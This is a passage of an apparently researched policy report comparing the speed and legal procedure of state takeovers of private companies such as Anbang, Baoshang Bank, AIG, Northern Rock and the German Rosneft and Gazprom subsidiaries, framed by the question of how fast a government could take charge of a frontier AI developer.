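# State takeovers of private companies: speed and procedure in China, the United States, Britain and Germany

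## What a state takeover is and which cases are compared

A state takeover is any act by which a government gains the power to run a private company, whether or not it also becomes the owner. Governments usually do this in an emergency, such as when a bank cannot meet withdrawals or when sanctions on an oil company's foreign parent drive away the business partners the company needs to keep operating. This report compares how soon the state can run a company after officials decide they can no longer leave it to its owners, and what procedure the state must go through first.

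The speed and procedure of takeovers differ a good deal between China, the United States, Britain and Germany, all of which have taken over large companies since 2008. These differences could also matter if AI progress became many times faster, for instance because AI systems were doing the research. A government might then want to take charge of a frontier AI developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of its time) within weeks or days. Whether the Chinese government could do this sooner than the US government is conjecture, but the dates of the earlier takeovers are known.

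### Control, ownership and veto

Operating control is the power to appoint a company's managers and direct its business. A state can have it without owning any of the company's shares. When China's insurance regulator took over Anbang Insurance Group in February 2018, a 31-person working group assumed the functions of the shareholders' meeting, the board of directors and the supervisory board, according to *Anbang Taken Over by Insurance Regulator*, a report by the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin. The regulator said Anbang would stay a private company. The Chinese term for this procedure is *jieguan*, or regulatory takeover, in which a financial regulator replaces a firm's governing bodies for a fixed period.

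Germany achieves a similar result through trusteeship, in which a public body exercises the owner's rights while the owner keeps title to the shares. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates energy networks, is the trustee of Rosneft Deutschland, the German subsidiary of a Russian oil company. The agency appointed a new chief executive within a week of the trusteeship order.

Nationalisation is the transfer of a company's shares, and so its ownership, to the state. It normally also gives the state operating control, as it did at the British mortgage bank Northern Rock. HM Treasury's *The Northern Rock plc Transfer Order 2008* (2008) moved all the bank's shares to the Treasury's nominee at the beginning of 22 February 2008 and let the Treasury appoint and remove directors by written notice. But the state can gain control and ownership at different times. At American International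 Group (AIG), a US insurer, the chief executive chosen by the government was in the job in September 2008, but the shares did not reach a trust for the US Treasury until 2009.

A veto is weaker than either, because its holder can stop a company from doing something but cannot run it. Northern Rock was subject to one for about five months before its nationalisation. Loans from the Bank of England were keeping it in business, and their terms required the Bank's approval before any corporate restructuring, any substantial change in the general nature of the business and any dividend, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). The company also had to draw up a plan to conserve cash. The Treasury took care not to become a "shadow director", meaning someone outside the board whose instructions the directors habitually follow, and it left the first search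 for a buyer to the company.

A veto gave the government only limited control over Northern Rock's lending. The bank's "Together" mortgages ran to as much as 125 per cent of a property's value, and it wrote over £1.8 billion more of them between September 2007 and February 2008, while it had public money behind it. About £1 billion of this honoured commitments made before the crisis, and the Treasury judged that the bank needed some new lending to survive. The National Audit Office thought the Treasury could have sought tougher conditions, which it did not do. If the government had owned the bank, it could simply have ordered it to change its lending.

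It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a government has control of a company or only a veto. On the evening of 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve (2008), America's central bank, announced that the government would receive a 79.9 per cent equity interest in AIG and the right to veto dividends. The announcement did not mention who would manage the company. Reporters at a briefing that night learned that the government would name new management and could veto all important decisions, but the Fed's staff did not want them to write that it would "control" AIG, according to a contemporary New York Times item quoted by the trial judge in a later shareholder suit, *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States* (Wheeler, 2015). A government that names a company's managers and directs their business has operating control, even if its staff avoid the term.

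### Four dates

To time a takeover one has to decide where the clock starts and where it stops. Each case has up to four dates:

- The **crisis date** is the day of the first public or official act showing that the authorities treated the company as an emergency.
- The **decision date** is the day the authorities resolved to take control, where the record shows it.
- The **control date** is the day the state gained operating control in law.
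- The **ownership date** is the day shares passed to the state or to a state-run fund, if they ever did.

All four dates are fairly clear for Northern Rock. The bank announced its emergency support on 14 September 2007. On 17 February 2008, HM Treasury (2008) declared that the government had "today decided" to bring forward legislation for temporary public ownership. Control and ownership passed together on 22 February, a little over five months after the crisis began and five days after the decision. The five months include all the time ministers spent hoping for a private buyer. The five days mostly measure how fast the government could act, and they somewhat overstate that speed because the Treasury had put a team of officials to work on public ownership in September as a contingency.

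How quickly China took over Baoshang Bank, a lender in Inner Mongolia, depends on when the count starts. China's central bank and banking regulator announced on Friday 24 May 2019 that they were taking over the bank for a year, starting that day, according to Xinhua's *China's Baoshang Bank taken over for 1 year* (2019). If the announcement was the first official sign of an emergency, China went from crisis to control in under a day, five months faster than Britain. However, in a later account, available in English in Pekingnology's *How Tomorrow Group's Baoshang Bank Failed*, Zhou Xuedong, the central bank official who led the takeover team, traced the discovery of the hole in the bank's books to a special task force that began work in May 2017. Counting from then, the takeover took two years, much longer than Britain's.

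A fair comparison has to give counts from both starting points, since neither is obviously wrong. The task force was an official body, but its subject was the bank's majority shareholder, and its existence alone did not show that anyone was treating the bank as an emergency. The announcement is a firmer date, but by then the bank and its shareholder had spent two years raising funds to prevent a run.

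The comparison also favours secretive governments. If officials can keep a failing company's condition out of the news, its apparent crisis date moves closer to its control date and the state looks quicker. Britain could not hide Northern Rock's condition in September 2007, when customers queued outside the bank's branches and withdrew just over £4.6 billion in a few days.

The choice of endpoint matters most for AIG. The Federal Reserve's governors approved the loan terms on 16 September 2008, and AIG's directors accepted them that evening. Edward Liddy, the government's choice as chief executive, started on 18 September, and a binding credit agreement followed on 22 September. AIG issued the shares the next year. The takeover therefore took days if measured to control, but months if measured to ownership. Most of these dates are undisputed. In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United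 States*, the appeal judges, Prost and Wallach (2017), threw out the trial court's ruling that the government had acted illegally and declined to endorse its other findings of fact, but they relied on the same dates for the terms, the agreement and the shares.

### The companies

**Anbang** was China's third largest insurer, with 1.97 trillion yuan in assets. It had grown quickly by selling universal life policies, which combine a death benefit with a high-return investment, and had bought many foreign assets, including New York's Waldorf Astoria hotel. The authorities arrested its founder, Wu Xiaohui, in June 2017. According to BOFIT (2018), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, the regulator seized the company in February 2018 to keep it from insolvency and protect its customers. Despite a promise that Anbang would stay private, a state-backed fund injected more than 60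 billion yuan around the beginning of April, and the regulator then approved the fund as a shareholder. S&P Global Market Intelligence described the approval as confirming the nationalisation.

**Baoshang Bank** effectively belonged to the Tomorrow Group, the financier Xiao Jianhua's conglomerate. By Zhou's count, 35 shareholders tied to the group held 89 per cent of the bank, and between 2005 and 2019 the group took 156 billion yuan from it through 347 loans to shell companies. All the loans went bad. The state took over the bank, citing "serious credit risks", and put the state-owned China Construction Bank in charge of its daily operations.

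**The Tomorrow Group firms** are nine other companies from the same business empire, which two Chinese regulators took over on 17 July 2020. They were four insurers, two trust companies, two securities firms and a futures broker, with combined assets of nearly 1 trillion yuan, according to Caixin's *China Seizes Multibillion-Dollar Firms Controlled by Fallen Tycoon* (2020). The securities regulator accused the three firms it took over of hiding who owned them and of flawed corporate governance. Sources close to the regulators told Caixin that Tomorrow had embezzled money from many of its financial institutions and failed to repay it. Xiao had been under investigation since January 2017.

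**AIG** had over 200 companies operating in more than 130 countries and jurisdictions, with $830 billion in assets, according to GAO (2009), the audit office of the US Congress. One of its subsidiaries had sold credit default swaps, contracts that work much like insurance on debt, and much of that debt was backed by American subprime mortgages. As mortgage values fell, the buyers of the swaps demanded cash collateral. On Friday 12 September 2008, AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion. By the following Monday, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the amount AIG needed had risen above $75 billion. The Federal Reserve lent to AIG because it feared that a disorderly failure would spread through the financial system.

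**Northern Rock** was the fifth largest mortgage provider in Britain, with assets of more than £100 billion. It depended on borrowing from other financial institutions and selling its mortgages, and both sources of funding began to shrink in August 2007. The government guaranteed its deposits to stop a run by depositors, then considered two private rescue proposals and rejected them as too costly and too uncertain for the taxpayer.

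**Gazprom Germania** was the German arm of Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, and owned gas trading and storage businesses that German customers relied on. In the spring of 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Gazprom abruptly announced that it was giving up the company, and it was unclear who would own it. Germany's economics ministry put the company under trusteeship in April, and the German state became its owner later that year.

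Business partners of **Rosneft Deutschland**, and even companies with stakes in it, were cutting ties with it because of its Russian connections and the sanctions on Russia, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management of Rosneft Deutschland GmbH and RN Refining & Marketing GmbH*. On 16 September 2022, the ministry placed it and a sister company under trusteeship, partly to keep suppliers from refusing services that its critical operations needed. In February 2026, the ministry extended the trusteeship indefinitely.

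### How far the comparison can go

Seven cases is a small sample, and the Chinese cases are not independent of each other. The same man controlled Baoshang and the nine firms taken over in July 2020. The officials also overlap. Caixin (2019) noted that Li Guorong, one of the two leaders of the Baoshang team, had previously overseen the restructuring of a bank owned by Anbang. A team may well work faster on its second or third takeover than on its first, so practice could explain some of the speed of the later Chinese cases.

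The seven cases include only takeovers that happened. The US government let Lehman fail in the same week that it rescued AIG, and several regional lenders once controlled by Tomorrow went through government-led restructurings instead of a regulatory takeover like Baoshang's. Such cases have no control date and so cannot be ranked by speed, although a government's reluctance or inability to act is surely part of how fast it is.

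Five of the seven cases come from finance and two from energy. Financial regulators already license and inspect the companies they seize, which gives them a head start that officials wouldn't have with a software company. Most of the companies were also in distress, which gave governments leverage. AIG's directors accepted terms they disliked because nearly all of them thought bankruptcy would be worse. A profitable company with cash in the bank could refuse a similar offer, and the government would then need some power to compel it.

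Huaxia Life and the German trusteeships are partial exceptions. Huaxia, the largest of the Tomorrow insurers, still made a profit in 2019, though its profit fell by more than 77 per cent. The German trusteeships were a response more to threats to energy supply than to losses. Only the German cases involved owners controlled by a hostile foreign state, Russia, which probably made the decision easier at home than seizing a German-owned firm would have been.

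The most serious problem is that the records are uneven. The AIG litigation produced a 37-day trial, 36 witnesses and more than 1,600 exhibits, including emails that government lawyers wrote during the takeover. Britain's auditors published a critical account of Northern Rock thirteen months after its nationalisation. China has no comparable record. At the time of the July 2020 seizures, the authorities had still not disclosed the specifics of the investigation into Xiao, which had begun three and a half years earlier. Baoshang had last filed an annual financial statement in 2016 (BOFIT 2019), and the fullest account of its takeover comes from Zhou, the official who ran it. He is frank about the bank's failings and the regulators it corrupted, but he does not give the day Beijing decided to act. Chinese intervals measured from a public announcement are therefore best read as minimums.

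## How long China took from crisis to control

The Chinese state took control of Anbang, Baoshang Bank and the nine Tomorrow Group firms on the days it announced the takeovers. But officials had been dealing with the companies or their owners long before that. They detained Anbang's chairman more than eight months before its takeover, and they had been investigating the owner of the nine firms for about three and a half years by the time the state took those firms over.

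The table below gives the main dates, with the time from each step to the takeover in brackets. It also includes HNA Group, an airline and property conglomerate on the southern island of Hainan. The provincial government placed a team of officials, known as a working group, in the company in February 2020. HNA is not one of the seven takeovers used in this comparison, because it is doubtful that the state took control of it.

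| Company | Action against the owner | Inspectors or task force start work | State gains control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anbang | 9 June 2017 (259 days) | June 2017 (about 8 months) | 23 February 2018 |
| Baoshang Bank | January 2017 (about 28 months) | May 2017 (about 24 months) | 24 May 2019 |
| Nine Tomorrow Group firms | January 2017 (about 42 months) | May 2017 (about 38 months) | 17 July 2020 |
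| HNA | Chairman stayed in post | 2018 (14 to 26 months) | Doubtful; working group announced 29 February 2020 |

### Anbang from June 2017 to February 2020

In early June 2017, Anbang denied reports that the authorities had barred its chairman, Wu Xiaohui, from leaving the country, as Fortune (2017) noted. "Relevant departments" took him away on Friday 9 June, according to the Chinese business magazine Caijing, whose account Cole (2017), in *Anbang Insurance Chief Wu Xiaohui Said Detained Since Friday*, summarised. The next day, leaders of the China Insurance Regulatory Commission (CIRC), which regulated insurers, met Anbang's executives and confirmed that Wu was in custody, without giving specific reasons. On 14 June, Anbang announced that Wu could not perform his duties for personal reasons. A vice-president, Yao Dafeng, took over his work, according to Huang (2017), in *Where is Anbang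 headed after chairman Wu Xiaohui detained?*

CIRC also sent teams to Anbang that month. In its later statement, reported by Xinhua, it said the teams had carried out on-site checks and supervised the company's operations. Sources close to Anbang described a larger role for CIRC in South China Morning Post's *Regulators remove Anbang chairman Wu Xiaohui for 'economic crimes', take over conglomerate*, saying it had been making all the major decisions on business strategy and investment since June.

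If the anonymous sources are right, the state was running Anbang in practice within weeks of Wu's detention, and the February takeover mostly formalized that control. No published document confirms their account, but it is plausible because officials had also told Anbang to sell its shares in several banks, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Fox Business' *China takes over Anbang insurance, owner of the Waldorf Astoria*. Inspectors who only check a company's books don't normally decide which investments it should sell.

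The state gained legal control on Friday 23 February 2018, 259 days after the detention. Prosecutors in Shanghai announced charges against Wu the same day.

Ownership took longer to change hands. *CISF gives Anbang capital injection* (Li, 2018) reports that on 4 April, 40 days into the takeover, the regulator announced a capital injection by the state-backed China Insurance Security Fund. Intelligent Insurer's *China takes full ownership of Anbang* reports that the regulator approved the transfer of 98.23 per cent of the company to the fund in a statement on 22 June, 119 days after the takeover and 378 days after Wu's detention.

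The takeover of Anbang lasted two years, the maximum the regulator had set. SWFI's *Chinese Regulator Ceases 2-Year Takeover of Anbang Insurance* (2020) reported its end on 23 February 2020. By then a new company, Dajia Insurance Group, had taken over Anbang's assets. Much the same people stayed in charge. In May 2020, Dajia nominated the leader of the takeover team as its chairman and a deputy director at the regulator as head of its supervisory board, according to Caixin's *Anbang's Takeover Group Leader Nominated as Chairman of Successor Dajia* (2020).

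### The first day at Anbang

CIRC posted its statement on its website on the morning of 23 February. Anbang's shareholders' meeting and board of directors were to stop performing their duties from then on. A 31-person working group replaced them, with members from CIRC, the central bank, the banking and securities regulators and the foreign exchange agency.

The group's leader, He Xiaofeng, was director of CIRC's development and reform department and had a reputation as a hawk. In a CIRC journal article that same month, he had argued for putting some of the more aggressive insurers into bankruptcy and liquidation, so that their big shareholders would lose everything.

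Anbang had more than 30,000 employees and over 35 million clients, and the takeover group had roughly one official for every thousand employees. The group was too small to run the insurer by itself, so it needed the existing staff to keep working and concentrated on a few kinds of decision. CIRC's letter to Anbang's management required the group's consent for transactions, asset trades, contracts and the release of information, with an exception for "traditional insurance business". Staff could go on selling ordinary policies and paying claims without asking an official. The group also had the board's powers, so it could give orders as well as block decisions.

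Much else stayed the same. Anbang's debts and its claims on others did not change, according to *China Takes Control of Anbang Insurance to Curtail M&A Deals* (Tang, 2018). On Sunday 25 February, the property firm Sino-Ocean disclosed a written notice from Anbang saying it had no plans to change its stake in the firm, which had been almost 30 per cent the previous summer (Carrier Management, 2018). Builders were still remodelling the Waldorf Astoria in Manhattan to Anbang's plans.

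The authorities took control of Anbang before deciding what to do with it. According to IREI's *Chinese government takes over hotel investor*, CIRC had not yet decided whether or how to sell the company's assets. It left the takeover team to draw up plans for new shareholders, asset sales and a possible break-up, and to decide whether other insurers should manage parts of the business. This probably made the first day easier, because CIRC needed a letter and a team to take control and could settle the hard commercial questions later.

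Some of the legal paperwork also came later. By 16 March, three weeks after the takeover, the company register listed He as Anbang's statutory representative, according to Wang (2018), in *Quick Take*. A Chinese company's statutory representative, usually its chairman, controls its operations and acts for it in dealings with outsiders. The register may have lagged behind the appointment, so He may have held these powers earlier.

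### Two years of preparation at Baoshang Bank

The state took over Baoshang between 723 and 753 days after the task force on the Tomorrow Group began work. The count is a range because Zhou Xuedong, who led the takeover team, gave the task force's start date only as May 2017.

The public saw little of this. Baoshang reported a net profit of 3.1 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2017, months after the task force had started work, and then stopped disclosing financial data, according to Caixin's *Chinese Government Takes Over Bank Linked to Fallen Tycoon* (2019). The bank's published figures showed falling profits, but not that it was insolvent.

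The announcement shocked the markets. It was the first takeover of its kind by China's banking regulators in 20 years. Borrowing costs in the banking system jumped overnight, and the central bank injected up to 200 billion yuan to calm the markets, according to private estimates cited in Pekingnology. The central bank had promised Baoshang liquidity when it announced the takeover, as BOFIT's *Officials take over troubled Chinese bank* (2019) noted, but it had made no such promise to other small banks.

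Officials seem to have spent the two years trying to avoid a takeover. Zhou wrote that the Tomorrow Group and Baoshang "exhausted all means" to save the bank. The group was also selling its other financial holdings. By June 2019, it had shed its stakes in more than ten institutions, all of which had new shareholders, according to the banking regulator's statement in Caixin's *Mysterious Tomorrow Holding Offloads Stakes in 10-Plus Financial Firms* (2019). Finding a private buyer was cheaper than a takeover, but Baoshang's losses were probably too large to attract one.

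The takeover team's experience supports this. It hired outside professionals in June 2019, after taking control, to establish what the bank owned and owed. In September it began a restructuring meant to bring in private investors, but too few were interested.

Most of Baoshang's business went to a new bank, Mengshang Bank, which opened on 30 April 2020, 342 days after the takeover. Huishang Bank took the four branches outside Inner Mongolia. Mengshang's major shareholders included the Inner Mongolia government and a deposit insurance fund managed by the central bank. The state therefore gained a large interest in the business without buying Baoshang's shares, so there is no date on which it became Baoshang's owner, as there is for Anbang.

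### Nine firms in one day

After taking over Baoshang, the central bank tried to reassure the markets by describing the takeover as a one-off and saying there were no plans for similar action in the near future, according to Caixin's *Central Bank Urges Calm After Taking Control of Baoshang Bank* (3 June 2019). Regulators took over nine more of Xiao's companies 410 days later.

The start of the crisis at these nine firms is hard to date. The investigations of Xiao and his group did not single them out as emergencies, and neither did the central bank in 2018, when it put the group on a list of financial conglomerates whose ownership, internal dealings and funding needed scrutiny. The time to takeover therefore depends on the starting point, and the range is wider than in any other case. It was less than a day from the first public act aimed at the firms, between 1,143 and 1,173 days from the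 task force, and about four months more than that if counted from the investigation of Xiao.

The takeovers were carefully prepared. Caixin reported that two regulators acted on the same Friday and together named ten outside financial institutions to supervise or manage the firms' daily operations. One of the ten was a subsidiary of China Pacific Insurance, a listed group that had to tell its investors. *Announcement on the trusteeship of Tian'an Property Insurance Co., Ltd* (2020), which the group published on the day of the takeover, disclosed that the subsidiary would run Tian'an. The regulators must have recruited at least some of these institutions in advance, and the plan evidently stayed out of the news.

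The authorities were better prepared in later takeovers than at Anbang, where they had not decided by the first day whether to bring in other insurers. At Baoshang, they had a state-owned bank ready to run daily business from the start, and by July 2020 they could arrange the same for nine firms at once. The officials had probably learned from the earlier cases, although they had also had three years to think about this group.

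As at Anbang, the takeover teams at the four insurers and two trust companies exercised the functions of the shareholders' meeting, according to China Banking News' *China's Financial Authorities Take over Nine Insurers, Trust Companies and Brokers*. The regulators set an initial term of one year. In July 2021 they extended it by another year, until 16 July 2022 for the insurers and trust companies, saying they needed to do more to reduce the firms' risks, according to Caixin's *China extends takeover of nine Tomorrow Holding units* (2021).

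### The working group at HNA

HNA is the only Chinese case here in which officials intervened without first removing the company's head. The company had spent more than $40 billion on acquisitions around the world, including a large stake in Hilton, and had been short of cash since late 2017. Hainan province sent a first task force in 2018, made up mainly of creditors such as banks, according to Lin and Lin (2020), in *[Exclusive] No Takeover, No Bailout for China's HNA, Sources Say*. The task force did not solve the cash shortage, and in early 2020 the coronavirus left HNA's planes empty.

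On 19 February 2020, the province held an urgent meeting with HNA's chairman, Chen Feng, and put a deputy governor in charge of the case, according to Caixin's *HNA's Home Province Forms Working Group to Lead Rescue* (2020). A stakeholder meeting on Friday 28 February settled management changes. HNA announced the working group the next day, ten days after the urgent meeting.

Gu Gang, the head of a provincial investment company, led the group and became HNA's executive chairman. Ren Qinghua, an official from a development zone in Hainan, became co-chief executive. Chen stayed on as chairman, and a company representative said HNA's ownership would not change, according to Caixin's *China to Manage HNA's Debt as Virus Pushes Group Over the Edge* (2020).

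Whether this was a takeover depends on how much power the officials had. HNA insisted that actual control of the group had not changed. It added two seats to its five-member board for Gu and Ren, according to ch-aviation's *China's HNA Group to restructure debt with Hainan govt*, so officials held two of the seven seats. A source told Lin and Lin that HNA "won't be taken over" and that Chen and all the other senior executives would remain. The claim about the executives was not quite right, since Chen's son had just left as chief executive.

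But people chosen by the province now held two of the most powerful jobs in the company. Caixin also understood that Hainan would lead the restructuring and return HNA to its origins as a local airline, which meant selling its stakes in 12 Chinese airlines based outside the province. This looks much like directing the business, though HNA presented the working group as help it had asked for, and no known order gave the province legal control. HNA therefore has no clear control date, and the ten days measure how quickly a province could place officials inside a company that needed its help. HNA had to repay about 100 million yuan a day at the time, so Chen was in no position to refuse the help.

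### Does China act overnight?

China's reputation for taking over companies overnight is accurate for the last step, the change of control. At Anbang, Baoshang and the nine firms, the state took control within a day of the public announcement, with no waiting period or shareholder vote in between.

But work done during the longer timelines may have made the last step easier. With Wu in custody, Anbang had no chairman to rally shareholders or move assets out of reach. He was also at the centre of a network of more than 100 companies through which money had flowed into the insurer. The inspectors had eight months to learn the business, and when the 31-person team arrived, Anbang's managers had been working under official supervision since the previous summer.

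If this groundwork was necessary, China would need months to take over a company it had not yet inspected. But if officials mostly waited because they hoped to avoid a takeover, they could act much faster when they had to.

There is some evidence that the authorities could have moved sooner. Anbang was selling its bank shares and the Tomorrow Group was selling whole stakes in financial firms, which suggests that the authorities tried less drastic remedies first. They also did not wait until they fully understood a company. At Baoshang, they commissioned the full examination of assets and liabilities only after taking control, and at Anbang they left the main decisions about its future to the takeover team.

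Other delays may have had little to do with preparation. In April 2017, two months before Wu's detention, CIRC's head lost his job and came under investigation by an anti-corruption agency. That disruption may well have slowed the regulator's work on its largest case. The authorities also had reason to fear a panic. Guo Zhenhua, an insurance specialist at Shanghai University of International Business and Economics, told the South China Morning Post that without a takeover, the exposure of Anbang's problems could have led to a wave of customers cashing in their policies. That risk was a reason to have a team ready before any public announcement, but it hardly justified waiting eight months.

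Most of the delay was probably deliberate, but these cases do not show how fast China can act against an unprepared target. In the three clear takeovers, the state never seized a large company without first investigating for months while its owner was still free and in charge. HNA's chairman was free, but he cooperated, and an earlier task force had already reviewed the company's debts.

### The missing decision dates

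The authorities have not published the dates they decided to act in any of these cases, which makes it harder to tell preparation from hesitation.

The best clue comes from Anbang. According to the report carried by Fox Business, CIRC's letter telling the company that it had "decided to take over" was dated 12 February 2018, 11 days before its publication. CIRC may have held back the decision until after the Lunar New Year holiday, which fell in between. But the letter refers to Wu as already prosecuted, and prosecutors did not announce this until 23 February. Either they had filed the charges earlier, or someone revised the letter after dating it. China Banking News, citing CIRC's website, gives 23 February as the date of the decision. The interval from decision to control could therefore have been anything from less than a day to 11 days or more.

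The real decision may have come from above CIRC, so even a reliable date for CIRC's own decision might not settle the matter. Wu had married a granddaughter of the former leader Deng Xiaoping, and the takeover involved five agencies as well as the prosecutors. An insurance regulator seems unlikely to have arranged all this on its own authority. The published accounts do not reveal who else approved it, or when.

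The only hint of when officials decided to take over the nine Tomorrow Group firms is the central bank's June 2019 promise of no further takeovers. If the promise was sincere, they decided within the following 410 days. But it is weak evidence, because central bankers trying to stop a panic would probably not have announced further takeovers even if they had been planning them. For Baoshang, there is no similar evidence from the two years between the task force's discovery in May 2017 and the announcement. For HNA, the record includes the two February meetings, but not what was said at them or whether Beijing had told the province to step in.

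## How long the United States, Britain and Germany took

Western governments took between a few days and about six months to gain control of the four companies. The US government was running AIG six days after learning that it might fail, and Germany took over Gazprom Germania three days after its Russian parent announced that it had given up the company. Britain took 161 days to gain control of Northern Rock, and Germany took about six months with Rosneft Deutschland. Each government had control within five days of deciding to act. The dates of these decisions are much better documented than those in China.

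### AIG in September 2008

AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, had asked about government loans before the crisis, according to trial evidence set out by Wheeler. In July 2008, Timothy Geithner, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told him that a loan was unlikely because AIG was an insurer, not a bank. On 9 September, Willumstad asked about AIG becoming a primary dealer, a type of securities firm that could borrow from the Fed overnight. Setting up the necessary subsidiary would have taken at least two months, and AIG never applied.

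The crisis date is Friday 12 September, when Fed staff in New York reported that a shortage of cash threatened AIG's survival. The Fed spent the weekend encouraging a private rescue, but no investor would put up enough money in time. On Monday, Geithner asked JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs to assemble a group of lenders. Their bankers worked through the night but failed, mainly because AIG seemed to need tens of billions of dollars more than it was worth.

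On Tuesday 16 September, the Federal Reserve's governors approved an $85 billion loan. Geithner called Willumstad that afternoon, told him he would lose his job and gave AIG's board two hours to accept. By then the company was minutes from bankruptcy, according to Insurance Journal's *Timeline of U.S. Government's Rescue, Sale of AIG* (2012). The directors met at about 5 pm, and eleven of the twelve voted for the loan. Willumstad signed a signature page with nothing attached, which AIG faxed to the New York Fed at 8.44 pm. The final terms went out seven minutes later.

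The government had already picked his successor. A Treasury official took three hours to find Edward Liddy, the retired head of the insurer Allstate, and the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, immediately offered him the job. On Wednesday morning, Liddy and Sarah Dahlgren, the New York Fed official in charge of AIG, met the company's senior managers. Dahlgren had drawn up a list of first steps for taking control. AIG's board formally appointed Liddy on Thursday 18 September.

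The team overseeing AIG grew to hundreds of people, compared with the 31 officials who took over Anbang. It included about a hundred people each from Morgan Stanley and Ernst & Young, and AIG had to pay for the outside advisers.

The best date for when the government took control of AIG is 18 September, though 22 September, when AIG signed the credit agreement, is also defensible. Until AIG signed, the government had no binding right to any shares, and the terms circulated on 16 September were explicitly not legally binding. AIG's directors could in theory have changed their minds about Liddy, but they had little real choice, because the New York Fed had been lending AIG money since the night of 16 September and could demand it back at any time.

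### Six months to receive the shares

The government received its AIG shares in March 2009, about six months after it took control. The Fed's governors had approved warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. In the following days, government lawyers replaced the warrants with preferred shares that would carry 79.9 per cent of the votes as soon as AIG issued them. The lawyers also had to find someone to hold the shares, because officials doubted that either the Fed or the Treasury had the authority.

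Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, came up with the idea of a trust. Officials settled on it in a conference call at noon on Sunday 21 September, and AIG's directors approved the new terms that night. The New York Fed and the three trustees signed the trust agreement on 16 January 2009.

Waiting for the shares doesn't seem to have weakened the government's control. By October, Dahlgren was recommending replacements for AIG's directors. The government also kept changing the rescue while it waited. Insurance Journal lists another $37.8 billion in October and restructurings on 10 November and 2 March. The government exchanged its preferred shares for common stock in 2011 and had sold all of that stock by December 2012, according to Prost and Wallach.

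### How much warning the Fed had

The six-day figure for AIG depends on counting from 12 September. GAO's *Financial Crisis* (2011) found that warning signs had appeared a year before the loan, although Fed officials said they became acutely aware of AIG's condition only in September and had little opportunity to consider alternatives. Elizabeth Warren, who chaired a panel overseeing the bailouts, rejected that defence, saying in Truthout's *Oversight Panel Feds Jumped Too Soon to Bail Out AIG* that time was short partly because of decisions made over the previous three months.

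Warren was probably right that the Fed could have started sooner, because it had been monitoring AIG more closely since August. But even counting from the start of August, the takeover took 48 days, compared with two years between the start of the Tomorrow Group task force and the takeover of Baoshang.

The Fed also knew much less about AIG than Chinese regulators knew about Anbang. It did not supervise AIG directly, and its staff spent the weekend trying to work out the company's finances, whereas Chinese inspectors had been inside Anbang for eight months before the takeover. A state can evidently take over a huge and complicated company after a few days' study, at least if the directors agree. But AIG's troubles continued, and the Fed had to rewrite a deal that its own officials came to regard as too harsh.

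### Northern Rock from September 2007 to February 2008

Northern Rock's auditors warned the regulator on 11 September 2007 that the bank might not be able to continue in business, according to the Upper Tribunal's *Northern Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury* (2011), a ruling on shareholders' compensation. News of the Bank of England's emergency support became public on 13 September, and the lending began the next day.

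To gain time, the Treasury then guaranteed Northern Rock's existing deposits on 20 September and extended the guarantee to new ones on 11 October. By the end of the year, the Bank of England had lent the bank about £27 billion. The loans had a final repayment date of 12 February 2008, which the authorities later moved to 17 March. They could postpone this deadline because Northern Rock already had the money, whereas AIG had faced a deadline that only a huge loan could remove.

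The Treasury used the time to look for a private buyer for Northern Rock. The National Audit Office thought it was right to reject the bids it received, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded in 2012 that it had taken too long to nationalise the bank, as Johnstone (2012) reported in *Treasury too slow to buy up Northern Rock, says PAC*. Both judgements can be fair, since the bids may have been bad and the Treasury may still have waited too long for better ones.

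Once the government gave up on a private sale, it moved quickly. It announced the nationalisation on Sunday 17 February and introduced a bill on Tuesday. The House of Commons completed all its stages of the bill that day, according to the *Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* (2008). The House of Lords began considering the bill on Wednesday, the two houses settled their differences on Thursday, and the bill became law the same day. The shares changed hands at the start of Friday.

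Britain needed the bill because it had no permanent system for dealing with failing banks, as the House of Commons' *Banking Bill explanatory note* (October 2008) acknowledged. Edward Leigh, the committee's chairman, said in UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) that the Treasury's lack of preparation had been evident since 2004.

The new Act covered other banks too, though its main power lasted only a year. The Treasury used the Act again in September 2008 for the mortgage lender Bradford & Bingley. The regulator decided on a Saturday that the bank could no longer take deposits, and by Monday the state owned it. Having the law in place surely made this faster, but officials had also already nationalised one bank, and the financial crisis was much worse by then.

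### Gazprom Germania and Rosneft Deutschland

On Friday 1 April 2022, Gazprom announced that it had given up Gazprom Germania the day before. The following Monday, Germany's economics ministry appointed the Bundesnetzagentur as the company's trustee, which gave the state control three days after the announcement. The time is shorter if counted from the ministry's order, which was its first public emergency measure.

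The ministry used its powers under Germany's foreign trade law. These applied only in certain situations connected with the acquisition of a company, according to the law firm Oppenhoff's *Operation of critical infrastructures and public security* (2022). Gazprom's attempt to pass the company to a new owner probably allowed the ministry to use them.

The German government took ownership of the company on 14 November 2022, 224 days after taking control of it. In the meantime, Russia had imposed sanctions on the company and cut off its gas, and the company needed large amounts of public money to buy replacement gas at much higher prices.

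The takeover of Rosneft Deutschland took longer, although the company asked for help at about the same time. In March 2022, it told the ministry that business partners were refusing to work with it even where sanctions allowed them to, and that it might become insolvent. The ministry first issued a letter of comfort explaining that the sanctions did not cover the German subsidiaries, according to *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über deutsche Rosneft-Töchter ist rechtmäßig* (2023), a press release from Germany's Federal Administrative Court. When the company later asked for another letter, the ministry refused and considered a trusteeship instead.

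The ministry had been discussing a trusteeship for months by then. The court noted that the discussions began more than two months before the European Union adopted its sixth package of sanctions on 3 June. Officials must therefore have had the idea by early April, around the time they took over Gazprom Germania.

At first, German officials may have lacked a suitable power, since nobody was trying to acquire Rosneft Deutschland. On 12 May, the Bundestag passed an amendment to the Energy Security Act that created a broader one. The ministry signed the order four months later, on 14 September, after receiving indications that someone was trying to withdraw capital from the German companies. It published the order two days later.

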